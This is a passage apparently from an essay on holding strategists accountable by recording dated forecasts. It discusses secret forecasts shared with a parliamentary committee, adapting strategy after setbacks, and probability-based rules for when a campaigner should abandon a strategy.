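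Governments have a more serious problem, because publishing an honest forecast can weaken a threat. If an air force announces that it will stop bombing after six months without a surrender, the enemy knows how long to hold out. A government in this position should keep the form secret but give a copy to someone outside the group that wrote it, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance, which could compare it with the results. This is weaker than public scrutiny, since the committee's members may belong to the same party as the people who chose the strategy or share their hopes, but it is better than relying on those people's memory.

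Another objection is that good strategists adapt. Messinese, who worked on the entrepreneurship trials, contrasts the scientific approach with an "effectual" one, in which people try to turn bad news into new opportunities and to control the future rather than predict it. After an accident, for example, a campaigner with no hope of winning binding limits might use the publicity to win a law on reporting incidents. That could be excellent politics, and the form allows it, but the campaigner could not claim later that the reporting law was the original prediction. A campaigner who has a new theory would need to fill in a new form with its own date.

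Early tests can also lead people to abandon a sound strategy. On the campaigner's figures, anyone who gives up if one accident leads to no limits would abandon a true C 76% of the time. An alternative is to give up only if all five assumptions hold and there are still no limits. This rule would reject a true C only about 2% of the time, but it would reject a false one only about 21% of the time, because the assumptions rarely all hold. The campaigner can improve the test by making them more likely to hold. Drafting a bill in advance, for example, might raise the probability of A4 from 0.60 to 0.95. The rule would then reject a false C about 34% of the time and a true one less than 4% of the time.
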